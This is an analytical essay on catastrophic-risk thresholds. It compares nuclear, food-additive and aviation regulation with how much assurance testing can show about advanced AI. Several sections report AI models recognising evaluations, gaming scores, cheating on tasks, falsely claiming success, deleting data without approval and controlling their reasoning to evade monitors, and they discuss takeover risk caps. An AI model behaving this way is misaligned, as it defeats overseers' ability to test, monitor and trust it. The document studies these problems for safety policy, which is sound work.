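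*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reports the limits Starr recommended for nuclear power. The highest acceptable risk would be about 10^-4 deaths per person per year, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. Designers would aim for 10^-8, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone runs from natural hazards. In a city of a million people, the upper limit would allow 100 deaths a year and the design target one death a century.

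Starr's method treats the risks people live with as risks they have accepted. But some people may tolerate a danger only because nobody offered them a choice. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about the current risks of several technologies, and many thought they were too high. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and leave the decision to others.

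Britain adopted a similar pair of limits. The public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive say openly what level of risk it considered tolerable. The Executive did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. The framework has three bands for a member of the public's annual chance of being killed:

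- Above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances.
- Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP.
- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable and regulators will not usually press for more.

For workers, who benefit more directly and have some choice, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

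The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer had to prove this.

Suppose the duty applies to a plant that exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to an annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.4, and a new safety device would halve it. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, preventing 0.2 deaths is worth £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a device that cost £1 million. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator has to install the device if it costs £1.2 million or less. The Health and Safety Executive has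 suggested multiples from about 2 for low risks to the public to about 10 for high ones.

Within the middle band, the operator has no fixed number to reach, and the argument is about money and effort. Above the band, an operator who can't show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 faces an absolute barrier, however much it spends.

American regulators put more weight on numbers. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. Engineers can't easily compare a design with that goal, so the commission also uses simpler benchmarks. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives these as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor each year, and less than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. The commission's safety goals are policy, and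 it uses the benchmarks mostly to judge designs and proposed changes, although the paper describes the benchmarks as requirements that operators must meet.

The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, which is long enough to check the core-damage figure roughly. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores, about one for every 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American goal. The comparison is unfair to modern American plants, since Chernobyl had a very different design and a single tsunami caused all three losses at Fukushima. Still, the record shows that the true rate was not thousands of times higher than the calculations suggested, which nobody could establish for a figure of one in a billion.

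In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations and finish the new rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. He told it to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer, as well as the American counterpart of ALARP for radiation doses. If very small doses are harmless, some current precautions protect nobody, but if they aren't, relaxing the rules will let more people come to harm. Either way, a reactor that fails today's standard could pass a new one without any change to its design.

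### Two systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, the reactor that prompted the British inquiry, also posed a verification problem. It began supplying electricity in 1995 and was the first British power reactor to rely on software for its main protection system. The software monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous.

The reactor's builders first claimed that this system would fail no more than once in every 10,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. That was hard to support for a program of roughly 100,000 lines, and the regulator eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000.

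Even this took a great deal of work. Independent analysts compared the program mathematically with its specification and checked that the instructions the computer ran matched the code the programmers had written. Engineers also tested the system on simulated emergencies. The regulator wanted both a careful development process and a separate, independent examination of the result.

The weaker claim was enough because Sizewell B has a second protection system for the more common kinds of fault. That system uses magnetic circuits with fixed wiring and no software, so a programming error can't disable both systems.

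If the reliability claimed for the software is lowered by a factor of ten, the simpler second system must be ten times more reliable to make up the difference. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and the chance that both systems fail must be no more than 1 in 10 million a year. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands, the second system may fail on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions. If the software fails once in 1,000 demands, the second system may fail on only 1 in 10,000 of them.

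The two systems might still tend to fail together, as separately written programs do. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to avoid assuming independence. Let p be the chance that the complex system fails on a demand, and q the chance that the simple system contains any flaw that could make it fail. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p · q

If the simple system has no flaw, it never fails, so both systems can fail together only if it has one. In the worst case, a flawed simple system fails every time the complex one does, and the chance that both fail is p multiplied by q. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

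An engineer might reasonably claim a 99% chance that a small set of fixed circuits has no relevant flaw, but nobody would claim this for a very large program. However, the formula requires trustworthy values for p and q, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be connected. For instance, a team that misunderstood what an emergency looks like could get both numbers wrong.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a reactor can also usually be made safe by stopping it. A protection system that shuts the reactor down unnecessarily costs the operator money but endangers few people, so the designers could make both systems quick to act.

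### When the law required zero risk

When Congress tightened the rules on food additives in 1958, Representative James Delaney of New York secured a clause forbidding the approval of any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, no matter how small the dose or how useful the additive. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960.

For other kinds of harm, regulators considered an additive safe if competent scientists were reasonably certain that it was harmless under the intended conditions of use, since complete certainty was impossible. The Delaney Clause left no room for this kind of judgement about cancer. As chemists learned to detect much smaller traces and toxicologists tested more substances on animals at very high doses, the ban came to cover more products, even though they were no more dangerous than before.

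In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It calculated that the lifetime risk of cancer was at most 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. If everyone in the United States at the time had used both dyes for life, these figures would imply about a 1% chance of one extra cancer from Orange No. 17 and about 27 extra cancers from Red No. 19.

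The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted for the purposes of the case that the risks were trivial, but ruled against the agency because Congress had written the clause without an exception for them.

Pesticides led to a similar dispute. The law let regulators weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw food, but the Delaney Clause could apply when residues became concentrated in processed food. In 1987 the National Research Council pointed out that these rules could make people less safe. A new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk might fail, leaving farmers with an older, more dangerous one that regulators had approved under different rules.

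The Environmental Protection Agency responded by allowing residues that posed negligible risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court rejected this approach for four pesticides, again because the clause allowed no exceptions. The agency then faced having to withdraw many other uses it considered safe.

In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure. For pesticides that may cause cancer, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of around 1 in a million. The new law was stricter in some respects, since it removed most of the old scope for weighing benefits against risks and added a further safety margin for children.

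The Delaney Clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, which was enough under the clause. The agency said that the hormonal mechanism responsible in rats doesn't occur in humans, and that studies in other animals and in people hadn't shown the same effect.

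The pesticides were no safer in 1997 than in 1995, so the barrier had been the law. But the new standard helped only because regulators already had evidence that they thought put the risk below the new limit. If the lowest upper bound they could defend for a pesticide's risk had been 1 in 100, a limit of 1 in a million would also have kept it off the market.

The figure of 1 in 19 billion depended on a model that extrapolated from large doses in animals to tiny doses in people, and the model was far more likely than that to be wrong. Regulators could accept this uncertainty because even a badly mistaken approval would harm a limited number of people and could be withdrawn.

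### Does the comparison with advanced AI hold?

Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and argue that AI regulation should borrow from all four. In each industry, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that they meet that standard, and inspectors check. Behrens and Özcan accept that no single industry resembles advanced AI in every important respect. But most of what they want to borrow concerns who decides and who must produce the evidence, which doesn't depend on AI failing the way an aircraft does.

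Khlaaf and West make the stronger claim that AI models used in weapons or critical infrastructure should meet the safety thresholds that already apply there. They also reject the idea that an AI need only match the average human, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Their case is persuasive when a model replaces part of an existing system. If an AI controls an aircraft, the worst accident is still an air crash, and passengers have no reason to accept a higher risk just because the controller is a neural network. It is harder to see which existing threshold would apply to a general system that millions of people use for different purposes.

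One difference is the size of the worst possible accident. Regulators mistakenly approved the 737 MAX as safe, but the aviation industry survived the crashes and investigators could study the wreckage. If a mistaken safety case led to human extinction, nobody would be left to correct it.

How a standard counts deaths also matters. Starr distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk to society of many people dying together. An annual risk of 1 in a million for each of 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths a year, whether from 8,000 separate accidents or from a 1 in a million chance that everybody dies at once. The British bands for individual risk treat these two cases alike, so the Health and Safety Executive has a separate guideline for large accidents. Under that guideline, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in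 5,000 years. Copying only the better-known individual limits would leave out the part of the British system most relevant to catastrophes.

Established industries can also check their calculations against decades of experience. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist on people losing control of an advanced AI. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, still recommend adapting other industries' methods, with generous safety margins. They prefer limits that are "good, not perfect" to waiting for better data. But they also warn that estimates for rare and novel catastrophes may produce a very wide range instead of a clear line. If the plausible range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, a tenfold safety margin would cover little of it. A cautious regulator would have to use the upper end, and the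 system would fail almost any reasonable standard.

The first reactors had no operating record either, but their designers knew how pumps, valves and pipes failed and could test them separately. The calculations for aircraft also rely on this kind of knowledge about parts. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of a valve with a known failure rate, and engineers can't yet break a harmful decision down into a few component failures whose probabilities they can multiply.

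For similar reasons, Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit advanced AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and the method becomes less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A confidently worded safety case could then give a false sense of safety. Regulators who rejected safety cases for that reason would still need another basis for their decisions, and it would lack the same knowledge of the dangers.

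Engineers understand the equipment around an AI better than the AI itself. This equipment includes power switches, network connections and simple programs that block certain actions. Engineers could follow the example of Sizewell B by combining a complex AI monitor with a simple device that cuts the system off.

Unlike a reactor, a sufficiently capable AI might look for ways around its protection system. In the Sizewell calculation, p was the chance that the complex system would fail in an ordinary emergency. An AI that could find and exploit a monitor's weaknesses might make the monitor fail almost every time. With p close to 1, the upper limit on the chance that both systems fail rises from 1 in 100,000 to nearly q, or 1 in 100. Even that limit holds only if the 99% confidence in the simple device allowed for a deliberate attack.

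Aviation regulators can approve software without a measured failure rate if its developers followed a prescribed process. A regulator could likewise specify how developers must train and test an AI and accept the result if they followed the rules. Aircraft software developed this way has a long record of seldom causing crashes, but no AI training process has a comparable record of preventing catastrophes in systems capable of causing them. Behrens and Özcan observe that regulators have often introduced thresholds only after a disaster, as the United States did for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed in Idaho. For the worst risks from AI, a regulator would have to choose a process before anyone had seen it fail.

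## Does assurance get harder as AI becomes more capable?

As AI becomes more capable, the same amount of testing may support a weaker bound on the risk of each new model. Meeting a fixed standard would then take longer, or become impossible if the assurance floor rose above the tolerance. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers particular methods at particular levels of effort, so it is more useful for judging whether assurance is becoming resource-intensive than whether it will become impossible.

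### Models that recognise a test

Failure-free trials count for less if a model can tell when somebody is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study that used simulated situations to tempt models to deceive, for instance by falsifying logs. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traced how often OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% during training aimed at capability, even though that training included no alignment tests. The researchers suggest that working out how a task will be graded may be generally useful for earning reward.

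Newer models show the same sign in other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found it in 41.1% of samples from Astra, released in September 2026, and in 27.7% from the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newer release did better in every closed-source family.

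The link with size is weaker among open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that awareness rises predictably with size across 15 of them. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 on the same scale, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the signal fell from 0.756 in Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to 0.586 in the one with 27 billion. If training methods cause most of the awareness, developers might be able to reduce it without giving up capability.

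The effect on a risk bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a tester sees no failures in n trials, but the model recognises a share r of them and always behaves well on those. Only n(1 − r) trials carry any information about real use, so the bound at 95% confidence rises from about 3/n to:

3 / (n(1 − r))

With 10,000 trials, the bound is about 1 in 3,300 if the model recognises none of them as tests, 1 in 1,700 if it recognises half and 1 in 33 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. These figures are optimistic because they treat the recognised trials as a random sample. A chance to do something catastrophic probably looks more like a test than an ordinary coding job does, so the model could recognise nearly all of the trials that matter.

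But recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was measuring, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

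*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found the opposite pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it said it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. The literature summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is just as mixed. In some experiments, changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, in either direction, and in others it made little difference.

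Tests can still rank models under these conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use. But a regulator with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 needs to know the failure rate itself, and an unexplained gap of 10 percentage points is a hundred times that tolerance.

Researchers can also count test awareness only when a model expresses it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic similarly accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

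The o3 study illustrates the difficulty. In the test about falsifying logs, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late capability training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such reasoning down.

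### When the measuring scale runs out

One way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it can't do long, complicated work, and so can't carry out a long, complicated attack. This requires an upper limit on what the model can do. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

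In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compares with Astra. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, so the result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
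| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite (2026) would take a person eight hours or more.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) METR's best estimate stayed modest even though this test could support only a very high upper limit, and an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm has to use the upper limit. None of these figures is a probability of harm, and a longer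 set of tasks could lower the limit again.

Longer tasks make each trial more expensive. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that tests are most useful when they match the mix and length of tasks in real use. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. That means 3,000 hours of running the model if each trial lasts an hour, and 300,000 if each lasts 100 hours, not counting the time to check the results. Cheaper computing could offset this, so the added expense alone delays verification but doesn't put a ceiling on it.

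### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can use a monitor to search this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, in addition to checking the model's actions.

Early in 2026, there was some reason to trust models' written reasoning. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports that a study led by OpenAI asked 13 models to control how they wrote it, and they succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model with so little control would presumably struggle to hide anything. By September, however, the success rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Forkast.

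OpenAI also found in its tests that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Even a monitor that saw the actions and their results as well as the reasoning did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card, as quoted by The Stack. Astra could also do much more without writing out any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

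The most worrying of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor, so they show that it sometimes can, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of a code hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious from the actions alone. Subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, would be much harder to distinguish from an honest mistake.

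The decline also doesn't have to continue as models improve. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, and several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating what did. If developers can identify and remove the cause, it would not create a permanent ceiling.

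### What a clean record is worth

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on 54,218 tasks drawn from past internal use of Codex. Another AI model simulated the results of any tools they used, and a monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, for actions such as deleting cloud data without approval, and Sol received 73. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

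If the monitor would have caught every level 4 action and the simulation matched real use perfectly, the clean record would put the chance of such an action below about 1 in 18,000 per task, at 95% confidence. This bound is the same for both models, even though Astra received fewer than half as many lesser flags as the other model.

The simulation was good but not perfect. A judge comparing each of Astra's simulated runs with the original mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The possibility of being tested came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Each run also covered only the last turn of a conversation, so the simulation could easily miss a plan that unfolded over many tasks.

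The monitor's reliability matters as much as the number of tasks. Let s be the share of level 4 actions that the monitor would catch. After n tasks with no flag, the bound is about:

3 / (n · s)

The bound from OpenAI's simulation rises to about 1 in 9,000 if s is 50%, and to about 1 in 1,800 if s is 10%. If nobody can defend any minimum value of s, the clean record gives no bound. Measuring s is difficult because OpenAI has seen level 4 flags only as false alarms or in artificial tests.

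When a monitor misses more of a model's dangerous actions, the upper bound on risk that can be demonstrated rises, even if the model is no more dangerous. Suppose two models have the same true risk, but the monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions by one and 30% by the other. The same clean record gives the second model a bound three times as high.

Learning that a model is hard to monitor should raise an expert's estimate of the danger only if dangerous models are more likely than safe ones to be hard to monitor. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If dangerous models are twice as likely as safe ones to be hard to monitor, learning that this model is hard to monitor raises the estimate to about 2%. The expert could reasonably remain calm, and a regulator who requires a demonstrated bound on the risk could also reasonably refuse approval.

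Developers could try to increase s by reading a model's internal activity directly. OpenAI is investigating this as an alternative to monitoring written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* for Astra, published in September 2026, says that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Developers would still have to measure such a tool's detection rate. The o3 study warns that training a model against a detector may make the model better at avoiding it.

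### Are newer models safer?

Newer models often have lower rates of the failures that are common enough to count. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages or other outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to roughly 1 in 480. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harm in 227 combinations of task and setup where the older Opus 4.6 had not, while Opus 4.6 did better in only seven. But each combination was run only four times, so four runs without harm rule out only failure rates above about 53%.

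Fakti's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* also suggests that misbehaviour does not simply rise with capability. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models gamed a score instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Evidence also suggests that AI can help make AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common failures to reduce, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and improving them. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

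Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

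An early experiment reversed the usual arrangement by having a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. If this continues to work, each generation could help align the next.

Such progress lowers a bound that is high because testers see many failures, since fixing those failures lowers both the true risk and the bound. For a rare catastrophe, testers probably see no failures before or after the fix, so the bound depends only on how many trials they ran and how much they can trust those trials. Audit scores of 65% or 72% are also far too imprecise to assess a risk of one in a million.

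Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a test. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, such as rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

Learning from experience can help with less serious harms. After incidents with a new model, OpenAI built tests from the observed failures and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Developers can't safely rely on this method for catastrophic harms, because a catastrophe would have to happen before they could write the test.

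### Does checking stay easier than building?

People who expect assurance to keep up with AI capabilities sometimes argue that checking work takes less ability than producing it, as with a Sudoku or a formal proof. If this were also true of safety research, people and older models could supervise much more capable systems.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large part of assurance work depends on human judgement, which may be wrong in a consistent way. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. But a safety case also requires people to judge what a laboratory test implies about a far more capable model, and how strong several related pieces of evidence are when combined.

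One worry is that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing safety case that is badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model may also repeat the same error across hundreds of apparently separate studies.

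Current models already give some cause for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Such errors are fairly easy to catch today because somebody knows the right answer. It is much less clear who would notice a subtle reasoning mistake in a safety case for a system more capable than its reviewers.

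Bowkis and colleagues give no probability that this will happen, but they explain why capability could advance faster than assurance. A developer can measure a capability directly and try again, whereas a mistake about catastrophic safety may become visible only after release. Under their argument, checking could still stay ahead if researchers can divide a difficult judgement into steps that people can check reliably, or show that training on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

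### How to measure the trend

Developers mostly publish failure rates, which can fall while the bound they can demonstrate rises. To track that bound, they would need to calculate it for each new model while holding the harm, the unit of exposure, the confidence level and the testing budget constant. They would also need to estimate how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. They can do this by planting known examples of misbehaviour, including some from models instructed to hide it, although planted examples may be easier to catch than natural ones.

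Repeating Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with every new model would show whether the gap between tests and real use is growing. The comparison would work best for minor misconduct that happens often enough to count, so applying the results to catastrophic actions would require an argument that the gap is similar for them.

Neither measurement can separate a long delay from a ceiling, because both use a fixed amount of effort. Blind audits would do this better. Researchers could secretly train hidden flaws into some models, leave others alone, and ask auditors to identify the flawed ones, recording how detection improves with time at several levels of capability. If auditors need 100 hours for one generation and 1,000 for the next but eventually find nearly every flaw, assurance is taking more work. If they never find more than 60% of the flaws however long they work, and that share falls with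 each generation, this would be much better evidence that the assurance floor is rising.

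## How much catastrophic risk should be tolerated?

Even if a regulator knew exactly how low a system's risk could be shown to be, they would still have to decide whether that was low enough. Proposed limits on the risk of an AI catastrophe range from zero to 1% a month for each company, and by some calculations even larger risks could be worth taking. The figures differ so much partly because their proposers answer different questions.

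### Zero, or close to it

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that anything less than 100% safety is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake, because for such risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people may get only one attempt at controlling it. Having only one attempt is a good reason to prepare for the worst case, but it doesn't make all risks above zero equally bad. If partial safety had no value, nobody would have a reason to prefer a 1% chance of extinction to a 90% chance.

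Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the acceptable risk of extinction above zero. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as reasoning that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that means 8 to 80 expected deaths a year.

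This result depends on two rough choices: the starting figure and how much to reduce it. Russell starts from 1 in 10 million a year, which is 1,000 times stricter than the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage at a reactor. Reducing that benchmark by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A much larger reduction could also be justified. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, so keeping expected deaths equal would mean lowering Russell's starting figure to about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

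Russell adds that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same interview includes much higher estimates from AI executives, such as 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but with no stated period. A risk of 10% spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so Pichai's figure could be consistent with Russell's.

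Russell also compares superintelligence to a plane that carries the whole world and never lands, and says people can't board unless they are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job. This sounds closer to Yampolskiy's standard than to a limit of 1 in a billion. Unlike Yampolskiy, Russell thinks people could build a safe superintelligence, though not with companies' current methods. He has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV. That would allow a looser limit for a stock market crash than for extinction.

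### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the risk before they build superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

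Sources disagree on how unlikely Compton thought this was. Tegmark's paper, which calls the story apocryphal, gives a figure below 3 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 33,000. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Compton put the odds at slightly less than 1 in 3 million in a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck. The second figure is about 90 times lower, so the story doesn't set a precise precedent for how much risk to tolerate.

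The Compton constant is also an estimate of the risk, so it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, which would fail almost any standard. But a company that calculated 5% would still have to decide whether to continue. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a calculation, it would create political pressure to make AI safer.

His paper suggests estimating the constant from experiments in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The result would apply to a single attempt at supervision. If the same danger recurred, the chance of keeping control would fall exponentially, as it does with repeated modifications. A useful limit would therefore have to cover both the size of each risk and how often people take it.

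### One percent a month

One proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have the US government cap the existential risk each AI company creates. The project, which forecasts AI progress, gives 1% a month as an example and derives it from what the United States could achieve without China's cooperation:

1. At full speed, it takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work.
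2. Going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.
3. Regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.
4. Three companies share the risk over 18 months, which makes 54 company-months.

If each company-month carries a risk of p, the total risk over 54 company-months is 1 − (1 − p)^54. A total of 40% implies p ≈ 0.94%, and a total of 75% implies about 2.5%, so the cap would remove more than half of the monthly risk.

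The project calls this threshold enormously high. It would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. Someone could therefore consider a 40% chance of takeover intolerable and still support the cap if the realistic alternative was a 75% chance.

The cap also differs from the assurance standards discussed so far because it applies to an average. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. If three equally weighted assessors gave 0.1%, 0.1% and 2.5%, the average would be 0.9%, and the company would pass even though one assessor put the risk at two and a half times the 1% limit.

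A regulator who wanted a demonstrable bound on the risk of takeover could not get one from a clean record in the time available. After 54 company-months without a takeover, the upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence would still be about 5% a month. Showing that the risk was below 1% a month would take about 300 company-months without a takeover, or more than eight years for three companies, and the AI systems would have to stay equally risky throughout. Even a tolerance as loose as 1% a month could create a ceiling if the regulator accepted only a clean record as evidence.

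### Weighing survival against growth

Other researchers calculate how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

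A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by g a year and has an annual extinction risk of δ. Let v be the value people place on a year of life, as a multiple of what they consume in a year. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

g > δ · v

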